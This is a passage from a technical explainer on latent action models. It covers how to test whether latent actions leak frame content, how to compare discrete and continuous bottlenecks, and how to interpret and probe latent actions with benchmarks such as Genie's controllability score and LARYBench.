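The team ran the test on Kinetics, a collection of human activity videos. The table gives the error in LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, where 0 means identical. "Tight" and "loose" refer to low-capacity and high-capacity versions of each bottleneck.

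| Bottleneck | Error without a cut | Error at a cut |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, tight | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| Sparse, loose | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Noisy, tight | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Noisy, loose | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| Quantised, tight | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Quantised, loose | 0.29 | 0.68 |

The error at least doubled in every case, so none of these models can pass a complete frame through the latent action. Garrido and colleagues suggest that the variety of web video makes copying hard to learn.

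They describe the absence of a jump as a necessary but not sufficient sign of copying. A model that copies every frame would also copy the frame after a cut, so a jump rules out complete copying. The absence of a jump would show only that the model is able to copy. Because a cut leaves it no other way to predict well, the model might encode the whole picture when the scene changes completely, yet encode only movement when a person takes a step.

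A jump in error at a cut does not rule out partial leakage. The loose sparse model's error at a cut was 0.50, compared with 0.66 to 0.69 for the three tight models, so its latent action must have carried something about the new scene. Pictures from the test confirm this, as more of the new scene became recognisable when capacity rose, though the quality stayed extremely poor. The error at the cut is a better figure to compare than the size of the jump relative to the starting error. The tight quantised model's error doubled, while the loose noisy model's rose about two and a half times, which makes the quantised model look closer to copying. But its relative rise was smaller only because its predictions were poor to begin with.

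The test also averages over the whole picture, so it could miss a latent action that leaks only the appearance of a cup or a hand. When something new comes into view, describing the change means describing part of the next frame. Garrido and colleagues attribute the small amount of leakage they saw to this, and don't consider it a problem in practice.

### Smaller swaps and other measures

Lee and colleagues adapted the idea to robot video, changing only the robot's body. They used recordings in which a simulated robot of a different type replaces the original and makes the same movement. The inverse model received the current frame with the original robot and the next frame with the replacement. The forward model received the original frame and the resulting latent action. If the latent action held only the movement, the prediction would show the original robot in its new position.

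In LAPA, which uses quantised latent actions, the prediction looked more like the replacement robot. The team measured similarity in decibels, where higher means closer. The prediction scored 7.3 decibels lower than usual against the original robot's next frame, but only 1.9 decibels lower against the replacement's next frame than when the model saw the replacement in both frames. Quantisation did not prevent this leakage because a few bits may be enough to indicate which familiar robot to draw, even though they can't hold a picture of it.

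The reservation about the scene-cut test applies here too, because one robot turning into another is a change between frames, and recording it reduces the prediction error. The result shows that LAPA's codes can carry appearance, but they may carry less of it on ordinary recordings, where the robot stays the same. Some models do ignore the swap. Lee and colleagues trained four versions of LAPA's latent action model from scratch. The ordinary version's prediction was 0.69 decibels closer to the replacement's next frame than to the original's. The other three versions, trained with action labels, paired recordings or DINOv2 features, gave predictions 3 to 4 decibels closer to the original's.

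Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CoMo*, proposed a measure that needs no altered video. It takes three evenly spaced frames and compares two latent actions, one inferred from the first frame to the middle frame and the other from the last frame back to the middle frame:

score = cosine similarity of z(oₜ₋ₙ, oₜ) and z(oₜ₊ₙ, oₜ)

Both pairs end on the same frame, so if each latent action is a copy of that frame, the two match and the score is 1. If an arm moves steadily to the right, the first latent action should encode a movement to the right and the second a movement to the left, which should give a lower score.

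Yang and colleagues tested the measure on LIBERO, the set of robot-arm tasks. Without quantisation or any other safeguard, the score was 0.989, close to complete copying. With a codebook of 128 entries, it was 0.810. Their own method, CoMo, scored 0.901. Its inverse model receives the present frame's features and the change in features from that frame to the next, but not the next frame's features directly. Adding the two inputs still recovers the next frame's features, so the method makes copying harder but not impossible.

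Training on 120,000 more varied videos of people, robots and everyday scenes lowered the score from 0.989 to 0.895 for the unprotected continuous model, from 0.810 to 0.405 for the quantised one, and from 0.901 to 0.851 for CoMo. But the score rose from 0.814 to 0.873 for a variant of CoMo that subtracts raw pixels instead of features, so these results only partly support the suggestion that varied video discourages copying.

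Garrido and colleagues point out that scores between the extremes are hard to interpret. A score of 0.9 doesn't mean that 90 per cent of the latent action is copied content. If nothing moves, the three frames are identical and any model without random noise scores 1. Such a model also scores 1 when a door swings open and back, so that the first and last frames match. A constant component shared by all latent actions would also raise the score. The measure is most useful for comparing similar models on the same clips, with still ones removed.

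A low leakage score may also just mean that the latent action has little effect on the prediction. *CLAW* (Ayalew, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem with a different measure. Anyone testing for leakage should first check that changing the latent action changes the predicted frame.

### Discrete or continuous

The results on web video favour continuous latent actions, but many uses involve only a few kinds of movement, and a small set of discrete codes can be enough for these. For example, Genie's eight codes are enough for a person to play a platform game, which also has few controls.

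Discrete latent actions also worked well for simple robot movements in the study by Garrido and colleagues. The team trained a small network to translate real commands into latent actions, then used the world models to plan how to move an arm to a goal. With the loosest quantised latent actions, the planned movement differed from the recorded one by 0.14 metres in total. This error was 0.10 metres for the best noisy model and 0.15 metres for a comparable model trained with real actions. Choosing the wrong bottleneck strength raised the error more than quantisation did, with the tightest noisy bottleneck giving an error of 0.49 metres.

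Yang and colleagues argue that quantisation discards fine movement that robots need. On LIBERO, policies trained with CoMo's continuous latent actions succeeded in 80.8 per cent of trials, against 73.6 per cent for the quantised version. The quantised version's policies used the inverse model's output just before rounding, which training had already drawn towards the codes. The unprotected continuous model, which was close to complete copying, also did better than the quantised one, at 77.7 per cent. A latent action can therefore leak heavily and still help to train a policy, so a good success rate is not evidence that it describes only movement. With the more varied training video, the quantised version did slightly better than the unprotected continuous one, at 78.7 per cent against 77.2, though CoMo still did best.

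Choosing a codebook size involves the same trade-off. In the published version of *CoMo*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) explain that a larger codebook captures more of the motion but risks encoding more background. When they applied latent actions from one video to a new scene, the unprotected continuous model's prediction included parts of the first video's background.

*What Matters for Latent Actions in Robot Learning* (Bu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far. It tests 41 design choices on three sets of robot tasks and concludes that the strength of the bottleneck matters much more than its type. The table gives average success rates (%) with each type of bottleneck set to a suitable strength. LIBERO-Plus changes the robot's starting position, and RoboTwin 2.0 uses two arms.

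| Bottleneck | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus | RoboTwin 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 numbers, no penalty | 91.3 | 44.5 | 85.2 |
| Noise | 91.0 | 43.3 | 85.9 |
| Sparsity | 91.5 | 46.8 | 83.1 |
| Quantisation | 91.0 | 51.7 | 82.1 |

On LIBERO, the type of bottleneck made almost no difference. Quantisation did best on LIBERO-Plus and worst on RoboTwin 2.0. Bu and colleagues suggest that discrete latent actions may cope better with unfamiliar conditions. Another of their results suggests that the benefit comes from a tighter bottleneck. When they reduced a continuous latent action to 8 numbers, success on LIBERO-Plus reached 52.6 per cent, about the same as with quantisation. RoboTwin 2.0 needs more detail because its tasks use two arms, and success there was 80.2 per cent with 8 numbers and 85.6 per cent with 32.

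The same study casts doubt on the practical value of CoMo's protection against copying. A continuous version of LAPO, whose inverse model sees the next frame directly, did better than CoMo on all three benchmarks, though by only 0.2 percentage points on LIBERO. The two teams used different policies and training data, which may explain their conflicting results. Both teams measured success at robot tasks, so neither result shows which kind of latent action is easier to understand.

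For robots on a tabletop, the evidence supports either type at a suitable strength. For web video, Garrido and colleagues found that continuous latent actions worked much better, probably because a short list can't cover so many kinds of change.

### What the choice means for an interpreter

A short codebook is the easiest to study. A person can try every code, count how often each one occurs in the training video and collect the clips that produced it. With 32,768 codes, trying each one by hand is impractical. But each code in a short codebook has to cover many slightly different movements, so a name such as "hand moves left" may hide differences in speed, grip or finger position. Even a short codebook can carry information about appearance, as the robot swap showed, so it helps to check whether the clips behind a code share a background or a type of robot as well as a movement.

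With a noisy bottleneck, each number's spread shows how precise it is. If a number has a spread of 0.5, a difference of 0.1 in that number between two latent actions probably means little. Calculating the penalty separately for each number also shows which ones the model uses. If a number's mean stays near 0 and its spread near 1 on every clip, it carries almost no information, and an interpreter can leave it out.

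A sparse latent action has fewer large numbers to examine at a time. Before naming one of them, an interpreter would have to change that number alone to test whether it has one consistent meaning. Garrido and colleagues used sparsity to limit information, and they tested each latent action as a whole.

The type of bottleneck also affects how to find examples to study. If the model has a codebook, an interpreter can pick an entry that the model uses. For a noisy model, the obvious method is to sample from the standard normal distribution that the penalty favours. For a sparse model, the interpreter has to start from a random point and repeatedly adjust it to lower the penalty. Garrido and colleagues compared such samples with latent actions inferred from real video. The two sets overlapped under tight bottlenecks but were easy to tell apart under loose ones. A random latent action fed to a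 model with a loose bottleneck may therefore produce an effect that no real movement would. Latent actions inferred from real clips are a safer starting point, but inferring them requires the inverse model.

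## Finding out what a latent action does

Bruce and colleagues compare working out what Genie's codes do to learning the buttons on a new controller. Trying each latent action and watching the result works for any world model that accepts latent actions from a short list, and it requires only the forward model and the list. Someone who also has the inverse model can apply a latent action from one video to another scene, search a video collection for similar latent actions, or check which parts of the frames the inverse model used. Each of these methods can suggest a name for a latent action, but the name may be wrong.

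### Press and watch

1. Choose a starting frame.
2. Apply one code for several steps and save the result.
3. Return to the same starting frame and apply the next code for the same number of steps.
4. Compare the results, then repeat the whole set from other starting frames.

A single step lasts a tenth of a second and shows little, so it helps to repeat a code for several steps. Bruce and colleagues repeated each code for four steps in their game examples and five in robot video. In the robot examples, one code produced movement down, another up and a third left from each of three starting frames. The team reused the game model's settings, so the robot model presumably also has eight codes, which would leave five unnamed. An interpreter would need to try those too, since some might duplicate others or have no visible effect.

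Two runs with the same code can also differ, because Genie generates each new frame partly at random. An interpreter should therefore run each code several times and check that the results differ more between codes than between repeats of the same code. If play is already under way, the earlier frames in the model's memory must also be the same in every run. It is better to compare the results of different codes with one another than with the starting frame, since some movement may happen under every code.

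Even a reliable effect can have more than one description. In one illustrated scene, a single code made Genie shift the foreground a long way, the middle distance less and the background only slightly, as platform games often do to suggest depth. The code could mean "the character walks" or "the camera moves". The two usually happen together in this kind of footage, so trying the code in more scenes like this one would not show which description is right. Starting from a frame at the edge of a level might, because the camera often stops following the character there.

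The forward model also adds effects that the code doesn't encode. When the team repeated one code for ten steps in the robot model, a bag of crisps changed shape. The code may encode only the arm's movement, with the forward model predicting how a bag in the arm's path deforms.

At Genie's speed of about one frame per second, holding each of eight codes for five steps takes 40 seconds. Doing this three times from each of twenty starting frames takes only 40 minutes. With a codebook of 32,768 entries, one run from one starting frame would take almost two days.

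When latent actions are continuous, an interpreter can instead apply ones inferred from real clips. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this with a world model for robots in *RynnWorld-Latent*. They extracted a sequence of latent actions from each of two source videos and applied both sequences to the same first frame. The generated movements differed, and each resembled the movement in its source video. Since the first frame was the same, the latent actions must have caused the difference. Zhao and colleagues call this a qualitative assessment, and it doesn't show how often the model follows a sequence correctly.

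### Genie's controllability score

Bruce and colleagues also wanted a number for how much the codes affect the video. They take a real clip and generate it twice from the same opening, once with the codes that the inverse model infers from the clip and once with random codes. They then compare both versions with the real frame using the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a measure of similarity in decibels:

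PSNR(x, x̂) = 10 log₁₀(M² / MSE)

M is the largest value a pixel can take, and MSE is the mean squared difference between the pixels of the two images. A higher PSNR means a closer match. The controllability score is

ΔₜPSNR = PSNR(xₜ, x̂ₜ) − PSNR(xₜ, x̂′ₜ)

where xₜ is the real frame at step t, x̂ₜ is the frame generated with inferred codes and x̂′ₜ is the frame generated with random ones. Bruce and colleagues use t = 4. If the codes had no effect, the two versions would be equally good on average and the score would be about zero.

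Based on this score, the team chose raw pixels over compressed tokens as the latent action model's input. The last column of the table below converts each score into the extra squared error that random codes cause, treating the average score as if it came from one frame.

| Footage | Input to the latent action model | Score (dB) | Extra error with random codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform games | Pixels | 1.91 | 55% |
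| Platform games | Tokens | 1.33 | 36% |
| Robot video | Pixels | 2.07 | 61% |
| Robot video | Tokens | 1.65 | 46% |

The comparison used smaller versions of Genie, with 1 to 2.5 billion parameters. On games, the token version had slightly better video quality, so a team that looked only at quality would have chosen the version that responds less to its user.

The score measures influence, though, and a code can have a lot of influence without a stable meaning. Suppose a game shows one white dot on a strip of 100 black pixels, where white is 1 and black is 0. At each step, the dot moves one pixel left or right. Half of the levels have a red border and half have a blue one. The model has learned two codes, A and B. In red levels, A moves the dot right and B moves it left, and in blue levels they do the opposite. Graininess in every prediction adds a mean squared error of 0.01.

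With inferred codes, the dot always lands in the right place, because the inverse model can see the border and the next frame. The error is 0.01 and the PSNR is 20 decibels. A wrong code gives two pixels the wrong colour, one black and one white, which adds 2/100 to the error, raising it to 0.03 and lowering the PSNR to 15.2 decibels. Random codes are wrong half the time, so their average PSNR is 17.6 decibels, and the controllability score is 2.4.

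The model's score of 2.4 is higher than any in the table, but A's effect depends on the level. A moves the dot right in red levels, so someone who pressed it only there would be certain that it means "right". Averaged over all levels, its effect on the dot's position is zero. A second model in which A always means "right" would also score exactly 2.4.

The score can also be misleadingly low or high. A code that reliably closes a robot's gripper changes few pixels, so it adds little to the score however much it matters to the task. Leakage can inflate the score. If a continuous latent action contained a copy of the next frame, the prediction from the inferred action would be almost perfect, while the prediction from a random action would probably show something else entirely. It makes sense to check for leakage before interpreting a high score.

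Influence also depends on the rest of the system. When Bruce and colleagues trained the same design with three different video tokenizers, the score ranged from 1.37 to 1.66. Fu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Is Not Acting*, isolated the forward model's share. They froze the inverse model of their system, ACT-LAM, so that the latent actions stayed the same, and trained five forward models of about equal size that differed only in how the latent action entered the network. Their score compares the error with inferred latent actions to the error when the average latent action from the training set replaces every one of them:

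U = (E_constant − E_inferred) / E_constant × 100%

The five forward models had different scores, and the team's own design made the most use of the latent actions over longer predictions. A latent action's influence therefore depends partly on the forward model that receives it. Greater use did not always improve predictions. In a separate comparison on videos of hands handling objects, adding the team's forward model to a baseline system raised the average error over 15 steps from 0.66 to 0.79.

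U is not directly comparable with Genie's score, because a random code may move the scene in a wrong direction, whereas an average latent action may produce only a typical movement or hardly any. Fu and colleagues also measure error in visual features instead of pixels.

### Swap

To find out what a particular latent action contributes, an interpreter can take it from one video, the donor, and insert it into another scene, the target. Xiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LAPT-Scale*, generated three short predictions for each pair of videos:

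- the donor scene with its own latent actions
- the target scene with its own latent actions
- the target scene with the donor's latent actions

The first checks that the model can reproduce the donor's movement at all. The second shows what would have happened in the target scene anyway, which matters because a hand beside a cup will probably reach for it under many latent actions. The third is the actual test, and it is most informative when the donor and target move differently, since a swap between two hands that both move left reveals little.

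LAPT-Scale learned its latent actions from 23,300 hours of first-person video. Xiang and colleagues show three pairs of donor and target videos. In each, the donor's latent actions redirected the movement of the hand and object in the target scene, while the scene's layout stayed mostly the same. This suggests that the latent actions encode change rather than the appearance of a scene. But the team describes the movement as relative to the camera, which is worn on the head, so part of the effect may be a head turn.

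Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *One Prior, Two Dynamics*, saw more specific effects with O2LaF, which builds both its inverse and forward models from the same pretrained video generator. Latent actions from one video made the camera tilt gradually upwards in a different scene. Others made a walking figure turn right and lean into the turn. When the team moved latent actions from a person to a robot, the robot reached in a similar direction and with the corresponding arm. Jiang and colleagues back up some of these examples with numerical tests, covered in a later section, of whether movements stay the same between scenes.

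A swap can also expose leakage, even in latent actions that match the real controls well. Jiang and colleagues built a version of O2LaF whose inverse model started from V-JEPA 2 instead of the video generator. Its latent actions matched the real camera controls slightly better than the standard version's, but after a swap, the donor's appearance showed through in the target scene. A linear probe recovered between 51 and 82 per cent of the variance in three measures of the donor's colour from these latent actions, compared with at most 22 per cent for the standard version.

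Separating a movement from its outcome is harder. In a donor clip of a hand lifting a cup, the hand and the cup both rise, and the latent action may describe both. If the interpreter applies that latent action to a scene where the hand misses the cup, the cup might rise anyway. Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem when they used O2LaF to check planned robot movements. They rendered each movement in a simulator with all the movable objects removed, inferred the latent actions from that video and applied them to a photograph of the real scene. In one case, the robot lifted a salt shaker in the full simulation, but the shaker stayed on the table in O2LaF's prediction. Nobody ran the movement on the robot, so it isn't clear which was right. But the donor video contained no shaker, so the prediction about the shaker must have come from the forward model and the photograph.

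Another thing to check is guidance, a setting that exaggerates the effect of a latent action. The generator makes one estimate with the latent action and one without, and the system extends the difference between them:

guided estimate = estimate without + w × (estimate with − estimate without)

In their camera tests, Jiang and colleagues used w = 3, which triples the difference at every stage of generation. Zhao and colleagues used 1.15 for their benchmark tests. Anyone looking at swapped videos should know the value of w and try w = 1, which applies no exaggeration. For O2LaF, the camera followed the donor almost as closely without guidance.

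Swapping needs both networks and at least one generated video per pair, so it is slower than pressing codes, but it works for continuous latent actions as well as for codes. It describes a latent action by example ("it does what happened in this clip") and doesn't show which of the action's numbers produce the effect.

### Retrieve

Retrieval works in the other direction. The interpreter runs the inverse model over a large collection of video and stores a latent action for every transition. They then pick one latent action as a query, find the transitions with the nearest latent actions, and look for what those transitions have in common. If the model has a codebook and uses one code per step, the interpreter collects the clips that share a code. If the latent actions are continuous, the interpreter has to choose a distance measure, such as the straight-line distance or the angle between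 vectors.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) retrieved clips this way in *WALA*, using a robotics model whose latent actions summarise the changes across four future frames. The nearest clips showed similar manipulation steps even when the objects, layouts and backgrounds differed. This is encouraging, because latent actions that mainly described the scene would have retrieved similar scenes. However, the paper gives example queries and doesn't report how often the retrieved clips matched.

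Similarity among retrieved clips is not always good evidence of what a latent action does. Neighbouring moments in one recording are nearly identical, so the search should exclude the query's own video. If most of the collection shows hands reaching forward, most of the results will too. A rare movement may have no close match, so even the nearest clips may be far from it. And if one of the numbers in the latent action has a large range, it can dominate the distance even if it has no effect on the forward model's predictions.

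If a search by latent action finds clips that share a movement, two comparisons help check whether the latent action represents that movement. Random clips from the same collection show how common the movement is. A second search can use the visual features of the starting frame instead of the latent action. If it finds the same movement just as often, the resemblance may come from similar scenes, such as kitchens where people usually stir pots.

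Once the inverse model has processed the collection, each search is quick. Storage depends on the latent action's size. At four bytes per number, O2LaF's 32 numbers per transition take up about 128 megabytes for a million transitions. WALA uses 32 tokens of 1,024 numbers each, which would take about 131 gigabytes.

Fu and colleagues plotted many latent actions at once with UMAP, a method that reduces long vectors to two dimensions while keeping neighbours together where possible. In the Procgen game BigFish, ACT-LAM's latent actions formed separate clusters for different directions of movement. The team coloured the points using the real controls, which an interpreter may not have. They also took 2,500 transitions for each of four directions and left out games without enough examples of all four. Ordinary play may be much less balanced, and a plot of it could look less tidy.

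Retrieval and maps describe what the inverse model records, but they don't show whether the forward model responds to it. An interpreter who finds a group of clips with a common movement should therefore apply the clips' latent actions to a new frame and see whether that movement appears.

### Look at where the model attends

Many inverse models are transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and use attention weights to set how much each patch contributes to the next stage of processing. ACT-LAM has eight learned queries, each of which assigns weights to a 16 by 16 grid of patches. Colouring the patches by weight and laying them over the frame produces a heatmap.

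These heatmaps usually look reassuring. Fu and colleagues found that ACT-LAM's attention concentrated on regions with obvious movement in both human and robot videos. Jiang and colleagues report that O2LaF often attends to moving agents, objects in use and the area around a hand or gripper. Liu and colleagues compared WALA with two other robotics models, UniVLA and Moto, on one simulated task. WALA's attention concentrated on the hands and objects, while the other two models spread theirs more widely over the scene.

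A heatmap shows where the information in a latent action may have come from, but not what it was. If attention falls on a hand, the latent action could encode the hand's direction, its grip or the colour of its glove. The attention pattern may also have existed before the latent actions were learned. Before training O2LaF, Jiang and colleagues gave its pretrained video generator some clips and the question "What is the action in the video?", and its attention already followed the active hands. In ACT-LAM, the queries receive the difference between two frames' features, so by design they get little information from still regions.

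Attention is also an intermediate step in the calculation. ACT-LAM mixes the outputs of its eight queries and then weights each one again before producing the latent action, so a patch with strong attention may contribute very little. When Fu and colleagues plotted each query's attention separately for one clip, most queries attended broadly to the regions involved in the action, and only the sixth was sharply localised. One clip is not enough evidence to call the sixth query a hand detector.

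To draw O2LaF's attention, the team smoothly enlarged the 15-by-26 map to fit the frame. They scaled the colours separately for each clip and each attention head (one of several sets of weights that the network computes in parallel), and clipped the highest values. Bright red therefore doesn't represent the same amount of attention in every clip.

Heatmaps take very little work to produce for someone with access to the inverse model's internals, so they are useful for choosing what to test. A researcher can then test the highlighted region directly by blurring it in both frames, inferring the latent action again and measuring how much it changes. Blurring an equally large region elsewhere gives a comparison. If both have the same effect, the heatmap has not identified a region that is especially important to the latent action.

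### Latent actions made of several tokens

Genie uses one code for each step, but many later models use a group of tokens. Moto describes each change with eight tokens from a codebook of 128. This allows 128⁸ combinations (about 72 quadrillion), which can carry up to 56 bits of information, compared with 7 bits for a single token. Because the tokens are used in combination, studying one by itself may reveal nothing.

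Suppose that a latent action has two tokens, each either 0 or 1, and that a robot arm moves right when the tokens match and left when they differ. Changing either token always reverses the arm, so both have a strong influence, but only the pair has a stable effect. If all four combinations are equally common, the arm moves right in half of the clips in which the first token is 1 and left in the other half. Collecting those clips would therefore suggest that the token is meaningless. Setting the first token to 1 while the second is 1 would suggest that it means "right", but doing so while the second is 0 would suggest that it means "left".

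An interpreter can look for such combinations by starting from a real latent action and changing one token at a time. With eight tokens and 128 possible entries for each, there are 1,016 single changes, which is manageable for a few starting points. If a token's effect depends on the others, the interpreter can change two at once, but there are more than 450,000 such changes. A more practical approach is to try replacements that occur often in real footage, and to swap whole groups of tokens before trying to divide them.

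Some models divide each latent action into parts by design. In RynnWorld-Latent, each latent action has 512 numbers for features of the motion, 64 for the overall action and 32 for the camera. During training, Zhao and colleagues sometimes removed the camera numbers, and sometimes the other 576. Because the forward model was trained on such inputs, an interpreter can remove the camera part and check whether the camera stops moving. In a model without this training, setting some of the tokens to zero may create an input unlike anything in the data, which may be the only reason for an odd result. The designers' labels still need checking, since the part meant for the action could also contain some camera movement.

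### Hand-picked examples and ready names

All four procedures end with a person looking at pictures. In November 2026, Jiang and colleagues acknowledged that understanding an individual latent action still depends largely on looking at the video it came from, and that the structure of O2LaF's latent actions remains poorly understood. Their model performs well enough to transfer movements between people and robots, but someone still has to watch the clips and decide what they have in common.

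A viewer with no fixed idea of what to look for will usually find a "meaning" even in a random set of clips. Suppose 40 per cent of the clips in a collection show a right hand moving. If someone picks six clips at random, at least four will show this about 18 per cent of the time. But the viewer might accept many other features, such as an upward movement, a closing grip or a turn of the head. With ten unrelated features, each as common as the first, at least one will appear in four or more of the six clips about 86 per cent of the time.

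Choosing which examples to publish adds to the problem. Three swaps in LAPT-Scale and three starting frames in Genie's robot model show that an effect can occur, but a reader can't tell how many other cases the researchers tried. Liu and colleagues chose six examples before looking at the results of a different test, in which they replaced WALA's tokens. Anyone can do the same for the procedures here by picking the starting frames, donor clips or queries at random in advance and keeping the failures.

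A proposed name also needs a test on new starting frames. One person could apply a code to several starting frames and name it "left". A second person would then see two generated videos from each of 20 new starting frames, one made with that code and one with another code chosen at random, and pick the one that better fits the name. Guessing would produce 15 or more correct answers only about 2 per cent of the time. If the second person does no better than guessing, the name may describe only the first few clips.

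## Measuring how much of the real action is in the latent action

Recordings that include the real actions can give firmer evidence that a code means "left" than watching generated video does. Robot datasets usually include motor commands, and some game recordings include key presses. Researchers can use these to test how well a probe recovers the real actions from the latent ones. A good score doesn't always mean that the latent action describes what the agent did, because the probe may have relied on other information.

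### Training a probe

1. Freeze the latent action model, so that the test can't change it.
2. Run the inverse model on the recordings, and pair each latent action with the real action taken between the same two frames. If the frames are five steps apart, use all five actions or their total.
3. Divide the recordings into training and test sets by whole episode.
4. Fit the probe on the training episodes.
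5. Measure its error on the test episodes.

The simplest probe is linear:

â = Wz + b

Here z is the latent action and â is the predicted real action. Fitting chooses W and b to minimise the average squared error. Dividing that error by the variance of the real actions makes it easier to interpret, since 0 then means perfect recovery and 1 means the probe does only as well as always predicting the average action. If z is a code, its number is arbitrary, so the probe should receive a row of zeros with a single 1 in the code's position.

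Step 3 matters because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If frame 100 of an episode is in the training set and frame 101 is in the test set, the probe can score well just by memorising the episode.

A small neural network can also serve as a probe. In their comparison of 41 design choices for robots, Bu and colleagues used both a linear probe and a network with two hidden layers of 128 units, and trained each for only 50 steps. A larger network might compute something that the latent action model never did. For example, if a latent action contained compressed copies of both frames, a strong probe could find the gripper in each, subtract the positions and predict the movement accurately, even though nothing in the latent action represented movement. A linear probe would probably fail. If a strong probe does much better than a linear one, the real action may be present only in a form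 that takes further computation to extract.

The size of the latent action also affects the score. A larger latent action can hold more detail, which tends to help the probe, but the extra dimensions can hurt when there are few labelled examples. In ordinary linear regression on 1,200 examples, adding 256 pure-noise inputs raises the expected error on new data by about 27 per cent. Bu and colleagues found that probe scores predicted robot success less well when the latent actions differed in size, and they recommend comparing only models with the same number of dimensions.

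### What the first frame gives away

When a gripper has just closed around a cup, it will probably lift the cup next. A probe might predict the lift from scene content in the latent action, even if the latent action contains no information about the movement. The probe's score therefore needs a baseline that shows how well the present frame alone predicts the real action.

In *CARE*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide such a baseline for a related question. They trained a predictor to identify which of the ten tasks in the LIBERO Goal suite a robot was performing, using the first frame either alone or with further information.

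| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First frame | 0.31 |
| First frame, repeated ten times | 0.33 |
| First frame and nine LAPA latent actions | 0.64 |
| First frame and nine CoMo latent actions | 0.71 |
| First frame and nine CARE latent actions | 0.84 |
| First frame and the next nine frames | 0.80 |

If the tasks are equally common, guessing would give 0.10, so the first frame alone triples the accuracy. Latent actions from LAPA and CoMo add much more. The result for CARE is harder to interpret because its latent actions come from an image and the written task instruction, which identifies the task. Shi and colleagues don't report withholding the instruction for this test, so the answer may have reached the predictor through the latent actions. That might explain why CARE's latent actions did better than the real frames.

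Identifying a task is also easier than recovering an action. Ten steps might be enough to tell that the robot is opening a drawer, but not how far its arm moved.

### LARYBench

LARYBench, released in April 2026, uses probes on a much larger scale. In *LARY*, Nie, Chen and colleagues (2026) assembled over 1.2 million short videos of people and 11 types of robot, totalling more than 1,000 hours, along with 620,000 image pairs and 595,000 recorded movements. They count 151 kinds of action, but describe 28 basic and 145 composite actions, which add up to 173 unless some overlap.

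The benchmark has two tracks. In the semantic track, the probe classifies the action, which may be a basic robot movement such as "move up" or a composite action such as "twist" by a person or a robot. In the control track, which uses four robot datasets, the probe takes a latent action inferred from two frames five steps apart and predicts the position of the robot's arm or arms at each step. If the team standardised the positions, as the scores suggest, always predicting the average would give an error of about 1.

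Nie and colleagues tested 11 models, including general vision models not trained to infer actions. They also built new latent action models by training LAPA's design on the features of such vision models. The table shows a selection.

| Model | Type | Semantic accuracy | Control error |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | General vision | 76.6% | 0.25 |
| DINOv3 | General vision | 68.7% | 0.19 |
| Wan2.2 | Encoder of a video generator | 49.4% | 0.30 |
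| FLUX.2-dev | Encoder of an image generator | 47.5% | 0.35 |
| LAPA-DINOv3 | Latent actions from DINOv3 features | 49.2% | 0.60 |
| villa-X | Latent actions for robots | 20.9% | 0.87 |
| UniVLA | Latent actions for robots | 18.0% | 0.87 |
| LAPA | Latent actions for robots | 20.2% | 0.97 |

Nie and colleagues conclude that general vision features are a better basis for robot control than latent actions learned from limited robot data. But general vision models don't have the kind of bottleneck that latent actions pass through. Their features describe the frames in detail, so the probe can compute the movement from them. The control probe, with layers 4,096 units wide, was large enough to do much of this computation. The benchmark is therefore better evidence of which features contain information about the action than of which model has isolated it.

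For models with a codebook, the team also probed the vectors before rounding, to avoid losing information. This is reasonable for comparing representations, but the scores may overstate how much information about the action the codes keep.

When Nie and colleagues increased the latent dimension of one such model from 32 to 1,024, accuracy on human actions rose from 60.9 to 72.6 per cent, while the control error fell only from 0.87 to 0.81. The smallest version used 3 per cent of its codebook, which may account for some of the difference.

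### Positions and displacements

The control track requires predicting the arm's absolute position, which is often visible in the first frame. Suppose the arm's starting position has a standard deviation of 20 centimetres, while its movement over five frames has a standard deviation of only 1 centimetre and is unrelated to where it started. A probe that used only the starting position would still explain 99.75 per cent of the variance in the final position.

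*RynnVLA-Latent* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection and offers a simple fix. It keeps the data and the probe the same, but has the probe predict the arm's displacement from its position in the first frame. The table gives the average errors of four robotics models, including the team's own, RynnLAM.

| Model | Error, absolute position | Error, displacement |
|---|---|---|
| LAPA | 0.97 | 0.93 |
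| Moto | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| DreamDojo | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| RynnLAM | 0.27 | 0.38 |

The order stays the same, but some datasets show much larger changes than the average. On CALVIN, one of the four datasets, Moto's error rises from 0.24 to 0.65, so much of its apparent success there probably came from the visible pose. Zhao and colleagues did not repeat the displacement test for V-JEPA 2 or DINOv3, so the large lead of general vision models may also be partly due to pose.

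The displacement test can also check whether the parts of a latent action match the names their designers gave them. RynnLAM's latent action has the same motion, action and camera parts as RynnWorld-Latent's. When the parts were probed separately, the "action" part had an error of 0.93, hardly better than the camera part's 0.95, so anyone who looked only in the "action" part for the robot's movement would miss most of it. The motion part had an error of 0.54, and the three parts together had an error of 0.38.

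### The gap between frames

Nie and colleagues repeated part of the control track with longer gaps between the two frames. The probe had to predict the arm's absolute position at every step in the gap, so a longer gap also gave it more positions to predict.

| Model | 5 frames | 15 frames | 30 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.04 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| DINOv3 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
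| LAPA-DINOv3 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| UniVLA | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| LAPA | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.77 |

FLUX.2-dev did best at 5 frames and much worse at 15. This fits the objection about visible poses, because an arm moves so little in 5 frames that its starting position is nearly the right answer. Over 30 frames, the probe needs information about where the arm went.

The latent action models were much steadier, and LAPA improved. Nie and colleagues take this steadiness as evidence that the models encode movement. But larger movements may just be easier to detect, and LAPA's error at 30 frames was still high. Repeating the test with displacements would help separate these explanations. Until then, probe scores are comparable only if they use the same frame gap.

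### LASR

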